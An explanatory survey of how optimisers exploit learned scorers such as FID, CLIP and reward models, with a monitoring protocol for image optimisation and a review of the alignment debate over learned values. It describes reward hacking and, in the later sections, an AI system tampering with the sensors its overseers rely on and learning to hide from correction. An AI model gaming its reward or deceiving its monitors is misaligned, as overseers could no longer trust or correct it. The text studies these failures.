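FID is also a learned scorer, with errors that an optimiser can find. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) first examined which parts of an image affect FID, by adding one image at a time to a set of 49,999 and tracing the change in FID back to regions of the added image. In photographs of faces, the most sensitive regions were mostly outside the face, on things like seat belts and bow ties. ImageNet has categories for those but none for faces.

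They then lowered FID without changing a single picture:

1. They generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2.
2. They gave each image a weight and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise the FID of the weighted set.
3. They drew 50,000 images, with the weights as probabilities.

For faces, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, and for scenes from 12.96 to 3.59. The paper notes that an improvement of this size would normally count as a major breakthrough, yet the new sets of images didn't look clearly better. Images with high and low weights had visible artifacts about equally often. The distance for faces fell by only 4% when recalculated with CLIP's features.

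This also happens by accident. Projected FastGAN, a GAN trained with the help of an ImageNet-trained network, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, but people preferred StyleGAN2's images. The distance based on CLIP's features matched their preference. This distance is a good check for GANs trained without CLIP, but a poor one for CLIP-guided images, because the optimiser has been adjusting those same features.

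Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained a generator directly on FID and reached 0.72 on ImageNet, where real photographs set aside for testing score 1.68. By this measure the generated images are closer to real photographs than other real photographs are, but people can still tell them apart. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the distance for generated images by the distance for real test photographs, and average this ratio over six networks. The real test photographs score 1 by definition, and the best generator scored 1.89. *AdvFD* (2026) calls exploiting a fixed network "Fréchet hacking", and keeps changing the network during training to expose new mismatches.

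FID can also get worse when nothing is wrong with the images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps raised ImageReward but also raised FID against COCO. When they split the distance into directions in feature space, two-thirds of the increase lay along one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. COCO is full of cluttered scenes, so the generator's tidier compositions raised its FID.

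FID is still useful for detecting large differences. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider high values a fairly reliable sign of failure, and Big Sleep's 66.5 is clearly high. A difference of one or two points between dissimilar systems is much weaker evidence.

### Warning signs in the code and the image

Some checks need no second network and cost almost nothing, so a program can run them throughout the optimisation.

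One measure of drift is the length of the latent code. For a d-dimensional Gaussian prior, (‖z‖ − √d) / 0.7 gives the distance from the typical length in standard deviations. Values beyond about 4 mean that the code has left the range the generator trained on. Since a code can have a typical length and still be very unusual, the program should also track the mean and covariance of short pieces of the code, as Tang and colleagues do.

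A normal code doesn't guarantee a normal image. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that longer runs add more and more unnatural fine-grained patterns to the images, even with Tang and colleagues' penalty on unlikely noise. Checks on the code would also miss the dog that scored as a cat if its code stayed close to an ordinary one.

The other cheap check is how much the score falls when the program alters the image:

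gap = s(x) − average of s(a(x))

where a is a random crop, shift or slight blur. A large gap means that the score depends on exact pixel positions or very fine detail. Some gap is normal, since a crop may cut off the cat's head, so the comparison should be with ordinary images from the same generator. A blur is a good test for the patterns in *Spectral Evolution Search*, because it removes fine detail and leaves the subject recognisable.

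If the run already averages the score over crops, as AugCLIP does, cropping the image will barely change its score, whether or not the image has drifted. The check then needs an alteration that the run didn't use.

### Curves of optimised score against trusted quality

The most informative record of a run plots a trusted measure against the optimised score. Gao and colleagues produced the standard examples, using language models. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then used most of these pairs to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

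They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a slightly different formula from the d(α − βd) of best-of-n:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). In both formulas α reflects the early improvement and β how quickly it wears off.

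"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods' curves look more alike. This plot is convenient for latent optimisation because a single picture has no KL divergence.

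A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score in these experiments. For a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. More training data for the proxy did help, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Aouad and colleagues later worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

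√( min( log M, K ) )

Letting the budget K grow much beyond log M, where M is the number of comparisons, is of little use. Doubling the useful budget therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements as the trusted measure.

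Image researchers have published similar curves since 2025, though the trusted score often stays flat instead of rising and then falling. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, PickScore and two other held-out scorers showed no consistent rise under any of the four rewards. *ReDiF* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to cut Stable Diffusion from 50 steps to 5, describes rewards that stay high or keep rising after the images stop improving. It uses held-out FID to decide when to stop training, which in one case was after 12 to 17 epochs. The best stopping point depended on both the model and the reward, so an engineer can't copy it from another project.

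Faults can also come and go, so someone who looks only at the final images might miss them. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that grid-like artifacts faded in and out during training with Flow-GRPO, an existing method. The researchers infer that the reward penalised the grids, but only weakly.

These curves are less conclusive than those for language models because they rely on FID or other learned scorers, which have errors of their own. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was the true standard by definition.

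### A protocol for one prompt

Suppose a program adjusts a GAN's 128-number latent code to maximise the image's CLIP score for "a photo of a cat". The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Before the run, score some real photographs of cats, some ordinary images from the generator and some known failures with every scorer. Drop any held-out scorer that can't separate the good images from the failures. Rescale the others so that real cats average 0.30, as they do with CLIP.
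2. Keep two held-out scorers, trained on different data from CLIP. Use one to decide when to stop, and leave the other until the end. Picking the best of 40 saved images by a scorer is itself a mild form of optimisation, so that scorer's verdict on the winner will be a little too generous.
3. Every ten steps, save the image and log its CLIP score, its average score over altered copies, the first held-out score and the length of the code.
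4. Stop when the held-out score hasn't improved for 50 steps, when the CLIP score passes 0.4, or when the code is more than 4 standard deviations from its typical length. Then go back to the saved image with the best held-out score.
5. Repeat from several dozen random codes. Check how much the results vary, and ask people two separate questions about them: whether each picture shows a cat, and whether it looks real.

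A made-up run, continued past the stopping point to show what happens, might look like this:

| Step | CLIP score | Altered copies | Held-out score | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 11.9 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 13.0 |
| 400 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 15.8 |

The first hundred steps improve the image, since all the scores rise together. Over the next hundred, the CLIP score rises by 0.04, while the score for altered copies of the image rises by only 0.01 and the held-out score falls slightly. By step 400, the latent code is more than 6 standard deviations too long. The image from about step 100 is the one to keep, although its CLIP score is far from the highest.

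Other runs will show other patterns while the CLIP score rises:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score flat, code normal, picture hardly changes | An adversarial point close to the start, like the dog | Average over altered copies, or start elsewhere |
| Large gap between the image and its altered copies | A fragile pattern that works only at exact pixel positions | Average over more kinds of alteration, or use a robust scorer |
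| Code far too long or otherwise improbable, with smears or repeated texture | The search has left the range that the generator learned | Constrain the code |
| First held-out score rises, second does not | An error that CLIP shares with the first held-out scorer | Replace the first with a less closely related scorer |
| Each picture is good, but different starts give almost the same one | Loss of variety | Reward variety, or stop earlier |
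| Distance from the generator's ordinary images rises, but people like the results | A change of composition or style | None, unless the change is unwanted |

Sometimes every automatic measure improves, but people still say the picture isn't a cat or doesn't look real. When this happens, the scorers share an error, and the rejected pictures should be added to the known failures in step 1 before the next run.

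## The dispute over what such images show about learned human values

A bad picture of a cat does little harm, because anyone can see that it is bad and delete it. Researchers in AI alignment worry about scorers that learn to rate plans, or whole futures, by how much people would value them. A powerful AI system might then search for the plan with the highest score, much as a latent optimiser searches for an image. The argument from images to values goes roughly like this:

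1. A network can learn a concept such as "cat" well enough to handle ordinary examples.
2. The image with the highest score for "cat" still doesn't look like a cat.
3. A network that learned human values from examples would make the same kind of mistake.
4. A powerful AI system would look for the outcome with the highest score, and would therefore bring about one of these mistakes.

Hardly anyone disputes that networks learn ordinary concepts well. The CLIP experiments are most useful for showing what the highest-scoring image looks like. It is much harder to test whether learned human values would behave like a learned concept such as "cat" when the score is maximised, or whether anyone would build a system that searches for the maximum score.

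### The most cat-like image

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that human values are fragile. He wrote that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values in detail. In 2019 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questioned this in an online post. She pointed out that someone who describes a face in words may forget the nostrils, but a network's imperfect model of a face usually still looks like a face.

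One commenter suggested that although adversarial examples show that a network's concepts can differ wildly from ours, perhaps only an adversary would ever find the places where they do. An AI system with a slightly wrong idea of the good might never come across them. The commenter proposed testing this by finding the image that a classifier scores highest for "cat" and checking whether it looks like a cat to people. If it does, the commenter argued by analogy, a network's idea of a perfect world would probably be good too.

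The commenter had already found a discouraging passage about feature visualisation, which said that optimising an image to activate a network's neurons gives noise and fine-grained patterns. damiensnyder later quoted the test in *damiensnyder's shortform* and recalled that top-scoring images usually look like "mutant cats with three faces and five eyes".

damiensnyder also asked whether such images are evidence about "siren worlds", bad futures optimised to seem ideal, or only a useful analogy. They are evidence as far as the causes are the same. The theory of over-optimisation needs only a scorer that is right on average and a search for its highest score, so it applies to plans as well as pictures. But how bad the winner is depends on the particular scorer and search, and experiments on images can't settle that for plans.

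The conjecture about adversaries has not held up well. Liu and colleagues were trying to turn a dog into a cat, not to attack CLIP. An optimiser that follows a score's gradient can find errors in the score even when no one intends it to.

### The "maximally facelike" image

Grace (2022) returned to faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a longer critique of the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI. Grace observed that networks that learn to imitate faces don't leave out the nose, even though faces could be called fragile because a picture without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. If networks can learn something as intricate as a face without missing anything important, Grace suggested, perhaps they can learn values too.

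Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

Several commenters thought this reply misunderstood face generators. A generator turns a random latent code into a face and does not search for the image with the highest face score. One commenter suggested that the fairest equivalent of the "most facelike" image is the one made from the most probable code, which is all zeros under a Gaussian prior. The commenter posted the image that StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN, produced from that code, and it showed a normal face.

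The picture is more impressive than it may seem, because StyleGAN made a good face from a code of length zero. Each code is a vector of 512 numbers with a typical length of about 22.6, so a length of zero is more than 30 standard deviations too short.

However, the picture doesn't address Soares's argument, because choosing the most probable code involves no judgement of how facelike the result is. That code may not even produce the most probable image. A generator may turn a large region of codes into nearly identical faces, which makes those faces common even if no single code in the region is especially likely. Probability is also a poor substitute for quality. Another participant noted that the most probable essay is a single word, or the same word repeated after correcting for length.

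Soares presumably meant the image that a scorer rates highest. For a GAN, the obvious scorer is the discriminator, the second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. One participant predicted that the image it rates highest would look at least as strange as the output of DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects, but added, "I haven't actually tried it". The participant also predicted that if engineers stopped training the discriminator and kept training the generator, the faces would stop looking human.

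### What the CLIP experiments add

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence, and that the wider community of critics has no standard argument to answer. Soares's remark about faces, however, is specific enough to test, and the CLIP experiments partly test it.

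The highest-scoring images that researchers have found for ordinary CLIP, when any pixels are allowed, look like static. Researchers can't prove by searching that they have found the best possible image, but it must score at least as high as Freiberger and colleagues' near-static image, which scored far above real paintings. The best possible image is therefore very unlikely to resemble an ordinary picture, though it could in principle be something stranger that people would still recognise.

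Some searches with an unmodified CLIP give recognisable images, but this doesn't show that the highest-scoring images are recognisable, because optimising the pixels directly can reach higher scores with worse images.

Robust scorers are better evidence against Soares, since Croce and colleagues used them to produce recognisable subjects even with an unrestricted search over pixels. A learned concept can therefore withstand much more optimisation than results with ordinary CLIP suggest, though robust training has its own drawbacks.

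The prediction about continuing to train the generator is also close to what happened when Gal and colleagues trained StyleGAN against a frozen CLIP and got adversarial images.

None of these experiments used a face discriminator. A discriminator learns mainly to detect its own generator's current mistakes, so the image it scores highest might well look even less like a face than CLIP's, though someone would have to run the search to find out.

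### Sampling a face and choosing a future

Those who sided with Soares argued that Grace had compared two different kinds of function. A face generator maps noise to a realistic face, whereas a model of human values would map a possible future to a score used to choose between futures. The model would have to stay accurate on whatever a search for high-scoring futures turns up, which is much harder than being accurate on typical examples.

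One critic replied that an AI system could plan by sampling too. A diffusion model of plausible futures could generate plans while a scorer steered it towards good ones, much as CLIP guidance steers an image towards a caption. Neither part would be enough alone, since a scorer that can recognise a good essay lacks what is needed to write one. The critic acknowledged that increasing the scorer's influence in such planners makes the plans score higher but become less and less realistic.

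Both sides could agree that the generative model keeps the results sensible, but they disagreed about the drawbacks. Soares's defender argued that it works by sacrificing quality for typicality, which matters little for faces because they are common in the training data. But an AI system meant to do something new, such as curing a disease, would need plans unlike any in its data.

A KL penalty weak enough to allow rare good plans also allows rare bad plans that are mistakenly given high scores. In a made-up example, a good new plan starts out a billion times rarer than an ordinary one and scores 0.2 higher. The new plan becomes as common as the ordinary one only when the penalty's strength β falls to about 0.00965. At that strength, a bad plan that started out equally rare, but mistakenly scores 0.3 higher than the ordinary plan, is more than 30,000 times as common as either of them.

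Soares's defender predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would rarely or never produce good faces, however carefully a classifier guided it. This experiment would be useful because the generator would have to produce something missing from its training data. The critic expected a planner to move gradually beyond its training data by training on its own output, and pointed out that people seem able to plan for strange futures.

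Zhai and colleagues' comparison of search methods gives some support to each position. Random sampling did better than a gradient search when the target was the Aesthetic Score, but worse on pictures that the generator rarely makes. Sampling may therefore be least useful for the unusual results that people might most want from a powerful AI system.

### Small errors everywhere, large errors in some cases

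The alignment researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to Grace's 2022 critique. They accepted that a learned model of values is safe to maximise if its error is small for every possible outcome, just as a CLIP score would be if its error were small for every image.

They expect a different kind of error, in which the model is nearly perfect for situations that people understand easily and completely wrong for some others. Their main example is an AI system that tampers with all the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If people rate outcomes by what the sensors show, a scorer trained on their ratings will score this outcome highly. More ratings of the same kind won't help, because they don't distinguish a good outcome from one that only looks good.

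Jenner and Treutlein argue that face generators show only that networks can produce more examples of what they have seen. But nobody has examples of superhuman performance for a network to imitate. The obvious way to go beyond imitation is to optimise against a discriminator, and they state flatly that the resulting "faciest image" is not a face. The CLIP experiments make this plausible, but it was still a prediction for discriminators.

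The sensor example also shows that the image experiments are too easy a test, because a person can look at the highest-scoring image and see that it isn't a cat. Someone who reads a plan for a national economy or looks at a doctored camera feed may make the same mistake as the scorer. Jenner and Treutlein conclude that even a perfect model of people's answers would be unsafe to optimise. Image experiments can't test this, because researchers treat people's judgement of the image as the truth.

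Whether an error counts as small also depends on how one measures distance. In the 2019 discussion, the commenter johnwentsworth argued that two outcomes may be close by a network's measure and far apart by ours. The altered photograph shows that this happens with images. People see almost no difference between it and the original, but by CLIP's measure it is much closer to the caption than the original is.

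johnwentsworth later gave a rough model of when such differences matter. Near the best outcome, a move of size dᵢ along each of several directions changes the value by about

½ Σ λᵢ dᵢ²

where each λᵢ is zero or negative and its size reflects how much people care about that direction. A move of 2 costs only 0.02 if λ is −0.01, but 20 if λ is −10. A scorer that prefers the wrong background for a cat is therefore harmless, while one that prefers three faces is not. johnwentsworth warned that this model has many problems, and it assumes that the search stays near the best outcome, which an over-optimised image usually doesn't.

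Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful. Shah thought adversarial examples arise because image datasets are too limited to teach human concepts, and predicted that networks with richer data, including touch and the chance to interact with the world, would learn roughly the same concept of a tree as people do. johnwentsworth agreed about trees but not about values, and objected that such a prediction is no basis for safety without a way to check that the concepts match, just as an engineer building the world's longest bridge would not rely on most earlier bridges having stayed up.

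### Recognising happiness and wanting it

An older argument used almost the same example. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then take that happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine better than any person at recognising expressions would not mistake a tiny picture for a happy human being.

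Evidence from images counts against Hibbard's answer. CLIP recognises ordinary examples well but still failed on a dog with slightly altered colours, and the theory gives no reason to expect that higher average accuracy would prevent such failures.

People who defend Yudkowsky's position today often make a separate argument, that a superintelligent system would understand what people meant but would not care, because training had given it some other goal. Critics answer that in 2008 Yudkowsky described the central problem as communicating categories such as "good" to a machine, and that modern networks learn categories far better than anyone then expected. Face generators and CLIP are relevant to whether networks can learn a category, but they provide hardly any evidence about what a system would pursue, since CLIP only computes a score.

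### AI systems that exploit their overseers

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean (2023) apply the argument to specific ways of training AI. Most plans for aligning a "main" system, the one that acts in the world, rely on "helper" systems to train or check it, such as a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. Rewarding the main system for a high score from the helper also rewards it for exploiting the helper's errors. In latent optimisation, CLIP has the helper's role.

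They estimate the danger by judging, rather than measuring, how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive would be.

| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human judges, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
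| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The table shows the same contrast as the argument about faces. Imitation is fairly safe because the system is trained only to match its examples, but Gleave and McLean note that its performance stops at about human level. Inspection tools are safer than reward models because the main system isn't trained directly on their output. But if engineers keep adjusting the system until it passes inspection, they are still optimising it against those tools to some extent.

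They doubt that more capable models will stop making these errors. In one of their examples, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against it. Go programs should be hard to exploit, since they are trained by trying to beat an opponent.

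Protecting networks against attacks also makes them less accurate on ordinary images. A leading defence of 2022 classified 84% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, a level that unprotected networks had reached four years earlier. Gleave and McLean estimate a 20% chance that researchers solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. They would count the problem as solved if nobody could exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many lesser errors remained.

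### Updating the scorer and limiting the search

One objector to this argument replied that a reward model only needs to be right, on average, about what the main system is producing now, not about every possible output. When the system begins to exploit an error, human reviewers see the bad outputs, their feedback corrects the reward model, and training continues. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means that engineers need more human feedback, and larger models have needed less of it. The objector also expected such failures to be harmless and to show up early, so companies would have good commercial reasons to fix them.

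A defender of the original argument agreed in part but thought that the amount of feedback might be enormous if people had to correct each error separately. The shortage would be worst when training teaches the system something no human can do, because it then needs many more rounds of training and people can't review outputs fast enough. Rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might also strengthen some part of the system that later learns to hide from correction. The defender suggested a cautious procedure:

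1. Train the main system for a while on the current reward model.
2. Collect human feedback on the results and update the reward model.
3. Return the main system to its state before step 1 and train it again with the updated reward model.
4. Move on only when people approve of what it does.

This should prevent the final system from keeping habits it learned by exploiting the reward model, but it requires repeating much of the training.

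The CLIP experiments don't test the continual correction the objector proposes, since they usually keep the scorer frozen. The closest evidence comes from retraining, and it is mixed. New searches still fooled the retrained CLIP and Nguyen and colleagues' retrained digit classifier, but their ImageNet classifier became much harder to fool. Those searches also ran against scorers that had stopped learning, which the objector wants to avoid.

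Many image searches also ran without constraints, whereas engineers who train language models usually add a KL penalty. Such penalties help with diffusion models, particularly against rare errors, so an unrestricted search over pixels exaggerates the danger for systems trained with them. But misshapen hands and objects still appear after current reward training, so the penalties don't remove the problem.

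The most striking images also came from a search against a single network. Combining scorers, as Eyring and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution if the scorers don't share the same mistakes. The image experiments may be realistic in one respect, because Freiberger and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded without CLIP's gradient, so keeping a scorer's inner workings secret would not have stopped it.

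### Whether an AI system needs a scorer at all

Alex Turner accepts that learned scorers fail under an intensive search but denies that alignment requires a scorer without such errors. Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that a grading scheme able to withstand any search is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". The essay gives the example of a system that cares only about how many diamonds a very intelligent person *thinks* a plan will produce. Such a system doesn't care about diamonds themselves, so a plan that misleads the person into expecting many diamonds serves its goal as well as a plan that produces them.

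Turner instead proposes training a system to value diamonds themselves, using rewards to shape what it cares about without making the reward its goal. Its values could then be imperfect without leading to disaster. Turner compares this to an otherwise kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home, but who can stay away from it if he knows this.

A critic replied that Turner's objection applies mainly to simple graders that engineers never update and that have to score a huge range of strange plans. A grader that drew on billions of remembered patterns and gave lower scores to plans that seemed underhand might not need to be perfect either.

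If Turner is right, high-scoring images are a good argument against building a system that maximises a learned score, but a much weaker one against learning values from examples. A latent optimiser cannot avoid images that CLIP scores too highly, because it has only the CLIP score to guide it. An AI system that partly understood its own mistakes might do better, but only if training had also given it a reason to avoid them.
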